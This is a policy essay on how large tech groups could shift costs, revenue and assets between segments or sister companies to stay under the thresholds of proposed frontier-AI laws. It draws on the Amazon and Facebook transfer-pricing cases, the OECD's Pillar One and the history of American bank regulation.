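In *Industry Window Dressing*, Chen, Cohen and Lou (2016) studied listed American companies. US regulators assign each company to the industry in which it has the most sales, so a company with two lines of business changes industry when the smaller one passes 50 percent of sales. An unusually large number of companies had just over 50 percent of their sales in whichever industry investors favoured at the time. These companies had lower profit margins and slower inventory growth than others in the industry, which suggests that managers had cut prices to sell more in the favoured line.

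Those companies appear to have changed their actual sales, which auditors check. A law that applied only to groups with more than half their revenue from AI would encourage groups to do the same. SpaceX got about a third of its revenue from its AI segment in the second quarter of 2026, and could stay below that threshold for some time by selling more satellite internet.

Moving costs between segments is easier, because the group's total stays the same. In *Valuation-Driven Profit Transfer among Corporate Segments*, You (2014) found signs that American companies shifted reported profit towards segments in industries that investors valued highly. In *Classification Shifting Using the "Corporate/Other" Segment*, Lail, Thomas and Winterbotham (2014) found signs that managers moved expenses from their main businesses into the "corporate/other" category. Both studies compare reported results with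 a statistical model's predictions, so they can't prove that any one company did this.

A company can have an ordinary reason for moving AI costs between the segments in its accounts. When Alphabet combined its two AI laboratories as Google DeepMind in 2023, it began reporting the new laboratory among its corporate costs. DeepMind had previously been in Other Bets and the Brain team in Google Services. The merger was a real change in how Alphabet ran its research, and it also raised the reported profit of Google Services by whatever Brain had cost.

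Congress could limit this by choosing the allocation method itself. Machine-hours are probably the best choice, because the software that assigns work to chips already records them. The rule would have to weight newer chips more heavily and divide idle time in the same proportion as busy time. Casper and colleagues would also require each developer to produce an itemised report that an auditor could check, with reasons for every estimate and exclusion.

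They also recommend separate triggers for cost and computing, so that passing either one is enough. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers apply only to developers that pass all three of its compute, revenue and spending tests, so a group that keeps its reported spending low escapes those tiers however large its training runs are.

### Which groups are close enough for this to matter

Alphabet's AI spending is above $10 billion by any reasonable method. Its "Alphabet-level activities" lost $27.3 billion in 2024 and 2025 combined, and the company attributes the losses "primarily" to shared AI research. If "primarily" means more than half, that research cost at least $13.6 billion over the two years. This figure excludes Waymo, AI work within the business segments and the full price of new chips.

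Microsoft spent $68.1 billion on research and development in its last two financial years, so it would pass the spending test if 15 percent of that went on AI. It would almost certainly pass under the bill's broad definition of AI. Amazon and Meta also spend tens of billions of dollars a year on technology, and counting only the AI share is unlikely to bring either below the threshold.

SpaceX is somewhat closer to the $10 billion threshold. Its AI segment had capital expenditure of $26.1 billion between January 2024 and March 2026. If less than 38 percent of that was for AI development, and the rest was for X, for serving Grok or for renting to others, capital expenditure on development would be below the threshold. But the group also pays for researchers and electricity, and the segment's capital expenditure was $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026 alone. SpaceX would have to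 attribute implausibly little of its spending to development to stay below the threshold for long.

The groups most likely to be near the line are companies that do a lot of research in fields close to AI. Nvidia, which designs AI chips and also trains its own models, spent about $29 billion on research and development in the three financial years to January 2025, according to its annual reports. It is far above $10 billion if designing chips for training AI counts as AI development, but could well be below if only work on models counts. This matters only if Nvidia has trained a model above the compute threshold, which outsiders may not know. Similar questions would arise at the $1 billion threshold for a bank or carmaker that trained one frontier model.

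Allocation would also matter more if the thresholds rose. The Under Secretary could raise them to keep up with the cost of training, and whether the largest groups reached the spending threshold might then depend on who pays for the data centre.

### Fees and separation

With a fee on AI spending, every dollar that the group attributes to AI changes the bill, however far its total is from any threshold. A 1 percent fee on AI development spending would cost the imaginary group $78 million if it attributed 40 percent of the data centre to AI and $114 million if it attributed 70 percent.

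Fees on revenue have the same problem, but worse. A 1 percent fee on SpaceX's AI segment revenue in 2025 would have been $32 million, or about $12.5 million without X's advertising. Alphabet doesn't provide even two figures to compare. Google Search and related products earned $224.5 billion in 2025, 13 percent more than in 2024. Alphabet reports that users clicked on 6 percent more advertisements and that each click brought in 7 percent more, which together account for the increase. It doesn't report how many of those clicks AI caused, and it probably can't know, because it would need to know what Search would have earned without AI Overviews and AI Mode.

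Microsoft's AI revenue is hard to isolate because some customers buy Copilot as part of a wider subscription, and the price of the bundle doesn't show how much they would have paid for the AI alone. If a government counted the whole subscription as AI revenue, it would also be taxing revenue from spreadsheets and email.

Separating the AI business into its own company would require deciding which assets, purchase commitments and leases it took, and a percentage alone wouldn't settle that. Alphabet's accounts divide $261.8 billion of property, equipment and leased assets between the United States and other countries, but not between businesses. At the end of 2025 the group also had $149.1 billion of purchase commitments, a large part of them for servers and other infrastructure. It had signed leases worth another $58.5 billion, mainly for data centres that it hadn't started using.

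Alphabet can charge its laboratory for 40 percent of a data centre without deciding who owns the building. A separate AI company would have to own or rent the space, and if it rented from another Alphabet company, Alphabet would control both parties to the contract and set the rent.

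## What does transfer pricing show about charges between sister companies?

Tax officials have long dealt with groups that control both sides of a contract. A transfer price is the price one company in a group charges another, and it determines where the group's profit appears. Suppose a laboratory in a country with a 25 percent profit tax rents chips from a sister company in a country with a 10 percent profit tax. If the group raises the yearly rent by $100 million, that much profit moves from the laboratory to the sister company, and the group saves $15 million in tax.

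A frontier AI law could ignore these prices if it counted only what the whole group pays outsiders, because payments between sister companies don't change that total. If the law counted only the developer's own spending, as the FRONTIER Act does on a literal reading of its affiliate definition, the parent could reduce the developer's counted spending by lowering the rent its sister companies charge it. Transfer prices would also matter if a government charged a fee on AI revenue or made a group put its AI business into a separate company, since much of that company's revenue would come from its sister companies.

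### How the arm's-length principle works

Most countries judge transfer prices by the arm's-length principle, the rule that a price should match what unrelated companies would have agreed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out the American version in *Amazon.com, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2019). If a group's prices fail the test, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can move income from one company in the group to another.

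Suppose a group's cloud company rents chips to its laboratory for $1.20 an hour. A tax official first identifies the terms of the transaction, including who bears which risks. A laboratory that can stop renting at any time has a different deal from one that must pay for three years whether or not it uses the chips. The official then looks for a comparable, which is a deal between unrelated companies on similar terms. If the cloud company rents the same chips to outsiders for $3 an hour with no commitment or $2 an hour with a three-year commitment, and the laboratory has made that commitment, the $2 rate is the better comparable. Finally, the official adjusts for any remaining differences, such as the size of the order, and sets a price. If that price is still $2, the official adds 80 cents an hour to the cloud company's income.

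Comparing internal charges with market prices works well when the group also sells the same thing to outsiders. It fails most often for technology that only one company has. A company with an unmatched search engine, for example, has little reason to license it to a competitor, so nobody can observe a market price. Even the type of deal may be unknown outside corporate groups. For example, American rules let a parent and its foreign subsidiary share the cost of developing technology, with each owning the results in its own part of the world. Unrelated companies rarely agree to share their most valuable technology this way.

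The U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025) describes how Congress responded to the lack of comparable deals for applying the arm's-length standard, which comes from 1935 regulations. By the 1980s a House committee was calling this lack a "recurrent problem". In 1986 Congress required payments for transferred technology to be commensurate with the income the technology produces. The IRS could then rely more on forecasts of that income, but companies could dispute the forecasts.

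### Amazon's transfer to Luxembourg

Amazon's first European subsidiaries, in Britain, France and Germany, each ran their own website and warehouses. In 2005 and 2006 Amazon brought them under a headquarters in Luxembourg, which had a central location and a relatively low corporate tax rate. A new holding company there agreed to pay part of the cost of developing Amazon's technology, and in return became a co-owner of the results. It also had to make a "buy-in" payment for Amazon's existing technology.

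Amazon reported a buy-in of $254.5 million, payable over seven years. The IRS put it at $3.6 billion and later reduced this to $3.468 billion, almost fourteen times Amazon's figure. Amazon separately valued its website technology, its trademarks and its information about European customers. The IRS in effect valued the entire European business and subtracted the physical assets, so its figure also included the experience of Amazon's staff and the prospect of future growth.

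After a six-week trial with thirty expert witnesses, the Tax Court mostly sided with Amazon in 2017, but it set the payment at about $779 million, three times what Amazon had reported. The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in 2019 because the regulations that applied to the case covered only assets that a company could sell independently. It added that the IRS would clearly have been right under regulations issued in 2009, or under a 2017 change to the statute.

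The same dispute could arise if Alphabet had to move Gemini into a separate company. "Gemini" could mean the current model's weights, the weights plus the training code and data, or all of that plus the staff who know how to build the next version. The weights lose value as better models appear, while an experienced team may keep its value for years. If a law ordered the transfer without listing the assets, a court would have to decide which ones to include, the question with the most money at stake.

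Amazon and the IRS also disagreed about the yearly payments for new development. According to The Tax Adviser's *Amazon wins transfer pricing case*, Amazon counted about half of its technology and content costs as development, and the IRS wanted to count all of them. The Tax Court rejected the IRS's figure and accepted Amazon's method with some adjustments. Any law that counts AI development spending would also have to settle how much of a mixed cost category is development.

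### Facebook's transfer to Ireland

Facebook, now Meta, made a similar deal with its Irish subsidiary in September 2010. The parent kept the rights to its technology in the United States and Canada, and the subsidiary, which had nearly 200 employees, received the rights for the rest of the world. Facebook had chosen Ireland partly to lower its tax rate. Facebook valued the technology and other rights the subsidiary received at $6.3 billion. The IRS first valued them at $13.88 billion and then, at trial, at $19.95 billion, according to EY's *Tax Court rules for first time that income method is valid* (2025).

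The 2009 regulations applied to this deal, and the IRS used their income method. To calculate the price, an economist forecasts the cash the subsidiary will earn under the deal, converts it to present value, and subtracts what the subsidiary could have earned from its best realistic alternative. In this case, the alternative was to license the technology instead of sharing the cost of developing it.

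The U.S. Tax Court accepted this method in May 2025 but rejected several of the numbers the IRS had used. One was the discount rate, the yearly percentage used to convert future cash to its present value. The IRS's expert used 14.44 percent, and the court chose 17.7 percent, which came from Facebook's original valuation papers. That change lowers the present value of $1 billion due in ten years from about $260 million to about $196 million. The court also left out $1.9 billion that the IRS's expert had included for "Other Revenue", a category separate from Facebook's advertising.

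The IRS and Facebook also disputed how much the Irish company should earn for selling advertisements. The IRS's expert used cost plus 8 percent, because Facebook had paid its foreign sales offices on those terms. Judge Cary Douglas Pugh rejected that rate because those contracts were also between sister companies, and because the sales offices had a guaranteed return while the Irish company took on the risk of poor sales. Facebook's expert proposed a commission of 21.3 percent of revenue, based on outside firms that resold Facebook's advertisements in smaller markets. Judge Pugh found those firms too different from Facebook's own sales team and chose cost plus 13.9 percent, the median for a group of independent advertising and marketing companies.

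Facebook's main expert changed his valuation as well as his method. He valued the parts of the transfer at $8.6 billion in total in his first report and $8.0 billion in his second, then settled on $5.9 billion at trial. The judge said the experts were advocating positions and that she had used "a large shaker of salt" to compensate.

| Transfer | Company's value | IRS's value | Court's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
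| Amazon to Luxembourg, 2005–06 | $254.5 million | $3.6 billion, then $3.468 billion | About $779 million |
| Facebook to Ireland, 2010 | $6.3 billion | $13.88 billion, then $19.95 billion | About $7.8 billion, subject to a final calculation |

Judged by the courts' figures, both companies set their prices too low, and the IRS's figures were far too high. Amazon's price was about a third of the court's, while Facebook's was about a fifth lower than the court's. The IRS's final figures were more than four times the court's for Amazon and two and a half times for Facebook. An AI regulator that had to value a model transferred between sister companies could expect disagreements of this size, since it would probably have less experience and fewer economists than the IRS.

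Facebook and the IRS also disputed how to divide the cost of future development. Under American cost-sharing rules, each company pays in proportion to the benefit it expects. Facebook put the Irish company's share for 2010 at 44 percent, and the IRS put it at 53.5 percent. The court approved the IRS's approach, with corrected inputs. Alphabet could divide the cost of Gemini among Search, YouTube and Cloud by the same rule, but it would have to forecast each business's gain before the model was finished.

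The Facebook case is still not over. In October 2025 the two sides were arguing about how to turn the ruling into a final figure, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Meta, IRS Spar Over Proposed Transfer Pricing Models in Tax Case* (2025). By then the IRS had also sent Meta a new bill for about $16 billion in taxes and penalties for 2017 to 2019. The IRS relied on a rule that lets it revise the price later if the technology earns far more than the payments implied. A TaxProf Blog commentary, *Facebook Decision Enables IRS to Seek Commensurate With Income Enforcement Against Meta* (2025), noted that Facebook's foreign pre-tax income in 2019 appeared to be four times its American income.

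Meta challenged the bill in December 2025, arguing that the May ruling had already settled the matter, according to TaxProf Blog's *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court* (2025). The IRS was still defending its regulations in September 2026, as Law360's *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill* reported.

Correcting a price with hindsight is useful in tax because a government can collect the money years later with interest. It is much less useful for a safety law. The court ruled on Facebook's 2010 price nearly fifteen years after the deal. With a similar delay, a developer that should have been in the strictest tier of the FRONTIER Act would have trained several generations of models outside it.

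### How much profit moves through transfer prices

Economists disagree about how much profit multinational companies shift. In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2023) compared foreign-owned companies with local ones in the same country. In tax havens, the foreign-owned companies earned far more profit for each dollar of wages. They treated the excess as shifted profit and estimated that multinationals moved 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries to havens in 2015, more than $600 billion. This total covers every way of shifting profit, including loans between sister companies, so transfer prices account for only part of it.

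Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double Counting Accounting*, argue that some of the larger estimates count the same profit twice, because American statistics can record it for both a company in a haven and a foreign company it owns. Correcting this reduced one estimate of the American tax lost in 2012 from 30–45 percent of corporate tax revenue to 4–13 percent. Tørsløv and colleagues used a different method, so the correction can't simply be applied to their 36 percent, but it shows how much these totals depend on how profits are recorded.

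In *Knocking on Tax Haven's Door*, Davies, Martin, Parenti and Toubal (2018) used French records of export prices to compare what companies charged their own foreign affiliates with what they charged unrelated customers. They estimated that mispricing cost France about 1 percent of its corporate tax revenue, and that most of the loss came from 450 companies exporting to ten tax havens.

That study covers physical goods that unrelated customers also buy, so its low figure is weak evidence about unique technology, which was at issue in the Amazon and Facebook disputes. Frontier AI involves both kinds of transaction. Cloud companies rent chip time to anyone who pays, whereas the right to use and modify an unreleased model has hardly any outside buyers. A regulator should therefore find it much easier to check charges for chip time than charges for model rights.

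### Pricing computing at market rates

The California Legislature's vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied its $100 million test to what the training would have cost at the "average market prices" for cloud computing when it began, regardless of what the developer had actually paid. Early versions of New York's RAISE Act also had a test based on compute cost, which the 2026 amendment replaced with the revenue test.

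Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 50 million chip-hours, roughly 23,000 chips running for 90 days.

| Price used | Price per chip-hour | Cost of training | Above $100 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The group's internal charge | $1.20 | $60 million | No |
| Outside price with a three-year commitment | $2.00 | $100 million | No, since the cost must exceed $100 million |
| Outside price by the hour | $3.00 | $150 million | Yes |

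The market-price rule stops the group from escaping the law by charging its laboratory only $1.20. That price might accurately cover the chips, the electricity and the building, but a stand-alone developer renting the same chips would have to pay the market price. Using the market price for both treats conglomerates and start-ups alike. It also means that nobody has to divide the cost of a data centre among several businesses, because the laboratory only has to count the hours it uses.

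The rule also affects smaller projects. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At $1.20 per chip-hour, a sister company could use 8.3 million chip-hours before exceeding $10 million, compared with only 3.3 million at $3.

But the words "average market prices" don't settle whether $2 or $3 is correct. The bill let the developer assess the price as long as it did so reasonably, and a developer close to the threshold could reasonably choose the price for long commitments, since most large buyers rent chips that way. A regulator could fix this by publishing a price for each type of chip every few months, much as tax authorities publish a standard rate per mile for business driving.

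A chip that a group designs for itself and never rents out is harder to price, because no one else sells it. A regulator could start from the rented chip's price of $3 an hour and adjust for speed. If the group's chip has 60 percent of the rented chip's maximum speed, its price would be $1.80 an hour and the training run would cost $90 million. But the group may have designed the chip for its own models, so that it trains them at 75 percent of the rented chip's speed. The price would then be $2.25 an hour and the run would cost $112.5 million. Both measures of speed are sensible, but only the second puts the model above the threshold.

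The problem is milder when a cloud company rents out its own chips. Google, for example, rents its chips to cloud customers, so an outside price exists, but Google sets it. Google would probably not change its prices for outside customers just to get one model below a threshold, since it would lose far more revenue than it would save in compliance costs. It might have a reason to if the same price also determined a large yearly fee.

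Legislators could instead set a price per operation that is the same for every chip. The cost test would then amount to a compute threshold that rises as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved, a model could use twice as many operations before its training cost reached $100 million. This would address critics' concern that ordinary models would eventually pass 10^26 operations, but it would also let more capable models fall outside the law each year.

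Congress could apply market prices to the FRONTIER Act's spending test by multiplying the computing hours used for AI development by a published rate. The result would differ from what the group had spent, because cloud prices include the cloud company's profit and idle chips would not count. That difference seems acceptable for a threshold, since officials could check the figure. But a group that had to pay a percentage fee on the result could fairly object that the fee covered money it had never spent.

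Market prices help much less with charges for the model itself. If Alphabet's laboratory became a separate company and ran the model for Search on its own machines, the closest comparable price would be what outside customers pay to use Gemini. But Search would use a special version at a scale few outsiders could match, and would expect a large discount. If the laboratory instead gave Search a copy of the model to run and modify, the deal would look more like Facebook's transfer to Ireland.

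Tax officials are still working out how to tell when a company is using its technology to provide a service to a sister company and when it is transferring the technology. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that writes the international guidelines on transfer pricing, is revising its chapter on services between sister companies. According to Miller & Chevalier's *No Summer Vacation (Yet) From Multilateral Tax Initiatives* (2026), the draft has more guidance on this distinction.

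Tax records could also help a regulator check how a group describes its spending. To qualify for a research tax credit, which was worth $3.9 billion to it in 2025, Meta has classed its AI data centres as "pilot models", according to *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments* (Dina, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. Senators have asked Meta to justify the claim, and the company says the facilities require real experimentation, according to *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%* (Gioino, 2026).

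Under the FRONTIER Act, Meta would have the opposite incentive: to classify as little as possible as AI development. Congress could make each group reconcile the two figures and explain any difference. Some differences would be legitimate, because the tax credit and the safety law define research differently. But a group that had told the IRS a data centre was an experiment would find it hard to tell the AI regulator that it mainly served advertisements.

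### Dividing a group's total by formula

Governments can also avoid transfer prices by using a formula to divide the whole group's profit. American states do this for their own corporate taxes. Many once gave equal weight to a company's sales, property and payroll in the state, but most now rely mainly or entirely on sales. Suppose a group earns $10 billion, and a state has 30 percent of its sales, 20 percent of its property and 10 percent of its payroll. The state could tax $2 billion under the equal-weight formula and $3 billion under a sales-only formula.

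With a formula, officials don't need to know what one sister company charged another or whether an outsider would have paid the same. The group can still change the result by moving staff or buildings, although customers are harder to move. Dividing data centre costs by machine-hours would be such a formula. Any formula is somewhat arbitrary, but the legislature chooses it once for everyone. Under the arm's-length principle, each group proposes its own answer and officials have to disprove it.

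The OECD's Pillar One plan would use a formula to give countries the right to tax part of the profit of the largest multinational groups with customers there, even if a group has no offices there. Governments agreed in October 2021 that this part, known as Amount A, would be 25 percent of a group's "residual" profit, meaning profit above 10 percent of revenue, according to KPMG (2021). The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from Digitalisation*, the detailed blueprint for the plan, starts from the group's consolidated accounts because internal transactions affect them less and auditors have usually checked them.

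Starting from the whole group can hide a high-margin business behind a low-margin one. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that Amazon's operating margin for the year would probably be 7.1 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OECD to Include Amazon in Global Corporate Taxation Scope*. That was below the 10 percent threshold, but its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, was much more profitable. Negotiators therefore considered taxing the cloud business as if it were a separate group.

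Suppose a group has a retail business with $400 billion in revenue and $12 billion in profit, and a cloud business with $100 billion in revenue and $30 billion in profit. The group's margin is 8.4 percent, below the 10 percent threshold, so it owes nothing under Amount A. If Amount A applied to the cloud business separately, $20 billion of its profit would be above the threshold, and governments could reallocate a quarter of that, or $5 billion. The group would then have a reason to assign more shared costs to the cloud business, because every $1 billion moved there would reduce the reallocated profit by $250 million.

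The OECD proposed using segments sparingly to limit the work for companies and for the tax officials who would have to check the segment accounts. Its blueprint assumed that companies could separate the revenue of covered activities from the rest, but that some couldn't do the same for profit. By default, officials would therefore apply the group's overall margin to its covered revenue. If a group had a 15 percent margin and $30 billion in covered revenue, they would assume $4.5 billion in covered profit. Only large groups whose businesses differed in specified ways would have to calculate profit by segment, and groups whose segments had similar margins would be exempt.

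The October 2021 agreement narrowed this further, so that governments would use segments only in exceptional circumstances, when a segment already disclosed in the company's accounts met the plan's thresholds by itself. Amazon Web Services would be easy to test under that rule, but Alphabet and Microsoft report no frontier AI segment. The OECD's more modest assumption, that a company can divide its revenue, also fails for Google Search because Gemini's share of its advertising revenue is unknown.

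Pillar One has not taken effect. In October 2023 the OECD published the text of a treaty that would have reallocated the right to tax about $200 billion of profit (VATupdate, *OECD publishes multilateral treaty to replace national digital services taxes*, 2023), but the plan needed ratification by the United States. In September 2025 an OECD official said that negotiations would resume only after countries settled their disagreements over a separate global minimum tax (Bloomberg Tax, *OECD to Solve Minimum Tax Deal Before Pillar One, Official Says*, 2025).

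Countries settled those disagreements in early 2026. They then began a new discussion about taxing digital businesses instead of trying to revive the treaty, according to Miller & Chevalier. The OECD is due to report on that discussion by the end of 2026. Countries have since asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work, as Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reported.

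## How did American banks work around the laws that defined and limited them?

Bank regulators have had a harder problem than tax officials disputing a transfer price, who mostly take the group's structure as given. Banks moved activities between companies, or dropped them, until a rule no longer applied. The best-documented cases are American. Congress repeatedly tried to define what a bank is and what its sister companies may do. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank that also supervises bank groups, then had to apply those definitions to firms that had reorganised to avoid them.

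Goodhart argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that effective regulation, "one that actually bites", tends to penalise firms inside the regulated sector relative to those just outside it. Business then moves to the unregulated side. If a safety rule makes a bank charge 6 percent for a loan that an unregulated lender can offer at 5.5 percent, some borrowers will switch, and the lending will continue with less supervision. Any rule strong enough to matter will probably cause some of this movement. A bank group can also keep its customers while moving business from a regulated company to a less regulated sister company.

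### A cap on the share of restricted business

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 kept banks out of most of the securities business. A bank could still deal in government bonds and underwrite them (buy new securities from the issuer to resell), but it couldn't do either with most corporate securities. Section 20 of the Act barred banks in the Federal Reserve System from having an affiliate "engaged principally" in underwriting and dealing in securities, but Congress didn't specify how much activity counted as "principally".

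The Fed turned the phrase into a numerical limit in 1987, when several bank groups asked to open securities affiliates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996), one applicant argued that a company's principal activity was its largest one, which would have let restricted securities make up to half of an affiliate's business. The Fed chose a stricter reading, under which any substantial activity counted as principal, and it measured activity by gross revenue. Business that banks could do themselves, such as trading Treasury bonds, didn't count as restricted. The Fed capped restricted revenue at 5 percent of the affiliate's total in 1987, 10 percent in 1989 and 25 percent from March 1997.

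Permitted revenue counted towards the total on which the limit was based, so an affiliate could do more restricted business by adding permitted business. Under a 10 percent limit, an affiliate with total revenue of $100 million could earn $10 million from restricted business. If the group moved Treasury trading that earned another $100 million into the affiliate, the affiliate could earn $20 million from restricted business, although the group traded no more Treasuries than before.

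Most bank groups with securities affiliates had set them up by moving permitted securities business out of the bank or other subsidiaries, Fogel (1990) told a House subcommittee in *Activities of Securities Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies*. They needed enough permitted revenue to make the restricted business worthwhile. Fogel was an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Bank Powers* (1990) adds that regional banks, many of which traded few government bonds, struggled to find enough revenue to move. Some of their officials described combining activities that made little sense as one business. But many of the transfers were less artificial, since most of the affiliates already dealt in permitted securities such as government bonds before the Fed approved them for restricted business.

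At first, the affiliates used little of the extra room they had created under the revenue cap. In the third quarter of 1989, the 13 active affiliates underwrote about $69 billion of restricted securities but earned only 1.8 percent of their revenue from this business. About 98 percent of the volume was commercial paper, short-term company debt that brings in low fees. The cap constrained them more once they moved into corporate bonds and shares, which earn much higher fees.

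The next table shows how much restricted revenue the cap allowed, counting that revenue as part of the total. This makes the allowance in the example above slightly larger than $20 million.

| Permitted revenue in the affiliate | 5% cap | 10% cap | 25% cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $90 million | $4.7 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $190 million | $10 million | $21.1 million | $63.3 million |

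Roughly doubling the permitted revenue doubles the allowance, while raising the cap from 5 to 25 percent multiplies it by more than six. A group would therefore have had to move a great deal of Treasury trading to gain as much as it did from the Fed's increases in the cap. The Fed also raised a similar cap on bank groups' non-financial data processing from 30 to 49 percent of the subsidiary's data processing revenue, according to its *BHC Supervision Manual* (2004).

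The ratio could also change even if an affiliate's mix of business stayed the same. The government bonds that affiliates held tended to be shorter-term than their corporate bonds. When short-term interest rates fell relative to long-term ones, permitted revenue from the government bonds fell and the restricted share rose. In 1993 the Fed let affiliates correct for this, but only five of the 41 affiliates were using the correction in 1996, because the systems it required were expensive and complicated. Brokerage commissions had also fallen, from 0.7–0.9 percent of the value traded in the early 1980s to below 0.4 percent, so affiliates had to handle more trades to earn the same permitted revenue. The Fed used these changes to justify raising the limit to 25 percent.

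The Fed had originally set a second limit, which barred an affiliate from having more than 5 percent of the domestic market in any one restricted security. An affiliate could not raise this limit by doing more permitted business, such as trading Treasuries. A federal appeals court struck down the limit because it thought Congress had been worried about banks' solvency, and an affiliate's market share had no bearing on that.

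Moving safe business out of banks also worked against the purpose of the law. A bank that handed its government bond business to an affiliate became smaller and less diversified. Fed officials acknowledged to GAO that the cap might be counterproductive in this respect. Two banking trade groups suggested measuring the cap against the revenue of the whole holding company. This would have ended the transfers, but at the 10 percent rate, a group with $5 billion in revenue could have earned $500 million from restricted securities.

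Congress repealed section 20 in 1999. It later used a group-wide ratio for a different purpose in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that responded to the financial crisis. Under one of that law's tests, a company is mainly financial if at least 85 percent of either its consolidated revenue or its consolidated assets comes from or relates to financial activities (Federal Reserve 2013). A company cannot change either figure by moving business among subsidiaries, but it can by buying an unrelated business. A group with $9 billion of financial revenue out of $10 billion would fall from 90 to 82 percent if it bought a retailer with $1 billion in sales. It would still meet the test unless its financial assets were also below 85 percent of the total.

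### Nonbank banks

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 gives the Fed authority over any company that controls a bank. Such a company could generally own only businesses closely related to banking, and it couldn't buy a bank in another state without that state's approval. These limits applied only if the company's subsidiary met the Act's definition of a bank. The Supreme Court traced the history of that definition in *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial Corp.* (1986).

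The 1956 definition covered practically every chartered bank and trust company. It included industrial banks, which offered limited checking services, though the Fed saw no policy reason to regulate their owners. In 1966 Congress narrowed the definition to institutions whose depositors had "a legal right to withdraw on demand". In 1970 it added that the institution must also make commercial loans, because one purpose of the Act was to prevent a few companies from controlling business credit. Both changes excluded institutions that seemed harmless. But they also meant that a company could own an institution that took demand deposits or made commercial loans, but not both, without owning a bank under the Act.

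Some of these "nonbank banks" avoided the deposit half of the definition. They offered accounts that worked like checking accounts but reserved a right, seldom used, to demand notice before a withdrawal, so customers had no legal right to withdraw on demand. Others offered ordinary checking accounts but gave businesses credit only by buying instruments such as commercial paper. Merrill Lynch, the retailer J.C. Penney and the conglomerate Gulf & Western entered the field, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), and the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal bank regulator, had given preliminary approval to hundreds of applications. Dimension Financial alone had applied to open 31 of these banks in 25 states.

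In 1984 the Fed tried to close both gaps by regulation. It redefined demand deposits to include those that a bank paid on demand "as a matter of practice", and commercial loans to include purchases of commercial paper and similar instruments. The Fed argued that nonbank banks had an unfair advantage over regulated banks and undermined the limits on interstate banking and on links between banking and commerce.

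The Supreme Court rejected both definitions without dissent in January 1986. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed that there was "much to be said for" regulating institutions that worked like banks, but said that only Congress could change the statute. The Fed also cited its power to issue rules against evasion of the Act, but the Court held that this power let the Fed police conduct within the Act's boundaries, not extend them.

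The Fed did better in court with section 20, where appeals courts found the words "engaged principally" ambiguous and accepted its reading. "Legal right" had only one plausible meaning, which left the Fed nothing to interpret. Precise wording made it clear to companies how to stay outside the law, and it left the regulator less room to respond than vague wording did. Vague wording would help a new federal regulator less than it helped the Fed, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told federal courts to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes.

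The Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987 closed most of the gap. According to GAO, its new definition of a bank covered most institutions with federal deposit insurance. A regulator can check whether an institution has insurance without studying its loans or the terms of its accounts. A company can't easily drop the insurance, because many depositors would leave. Existing nonbank banks could stay open with restrictions on their growth and activities, and some securities firms still owned one in 1990.

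The 1987 law also exempted industrial loan companies, which Congress had excluded in 1966. These are state-chartered lenders, many of them in Utah, that can take insured deposits. The Fed had warned in 1984 that their wider powers made them banks "for all intents and purposes". A company that owns one doesn't become a bank holding company if the lender meets certain conditions, which the larger ones generally do by not offering demand deposits. A carmaker or a retailer can therefore still own an insured lender without the Fed supervising the parent, although other regulators supervise the lender.

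### Foreign banks and the American holding company

Before Dodd-Frank, the Fed exempted the American holding companies of foreign banks from the capital requirements that applied to American banks, provided that the foreign parent was healthy. Capital here means money from shareholders and similar sources that can absorb losses. Dodd-Frank ended this exemption, effective 2015. Barclays had already changed the status of its American holding company, removing a capital shortfall that may have exceeded $12 billion, according to The Local's *Deutsche Bank plans restructuring to dodge US regulations* (2011), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

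Deutsche Bank did the same with Taunus, its main American subsidiary, which had $355 billion in assets at the end of 2011. Taunus was a bank holding company only because it owned a much smaller bank, with about $18 billion in deposits according to Institutional Investor. Deutsche planned to move that bank out of Taunus and leave the investment bank in. Reuters' *Deutsche Bank changes legal status of US unit* reports that Taunus gave up its bank holding company status from February 1, 2012, which spared Deutsche from putting billions of dollars into Taunus by 2015.

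A banking source gave a more favourable account in *Deutsche restructures Taunus to avoid unnecessary capital movement*, which was that the holding company would have had no use for the capital. Both accounts could be true. Deutsche could sincerely have thought the money was more useful elsewhere, and regulators could reasonably have wanted it in the United States in case the German parent got into trouble.

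The Fed responded with a rule that applied whether or not a foreign bank owned an American bank. From July 1, 2016, a foreign bank with at least $50 billion in American assets outside its branches had to put its American subsidiaries under one intermediate holding company. That company had to meet American capital requirements and undergo stress tests, which estimate its losses in a severe recession. The rule left out branches, which are offices of the foreign bank itself and not separate companies, and they remained under lighter American requirements.

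Some banks then shrank their subsidiaries. The Fed had listed 17 foreign banks that might need a holding company, and five of them ended up below the $50 billion threshold, according to *The new US intermediate holding companies* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. Royal Bank of Scotland had already promised the British government, its main owner, that it would shrink. Société Générale fell below the threshold in the second half of 2015. Deutsche's new holding company reported $203 billion in assets in September 2016, compared with the $355 billion Taunus once had.

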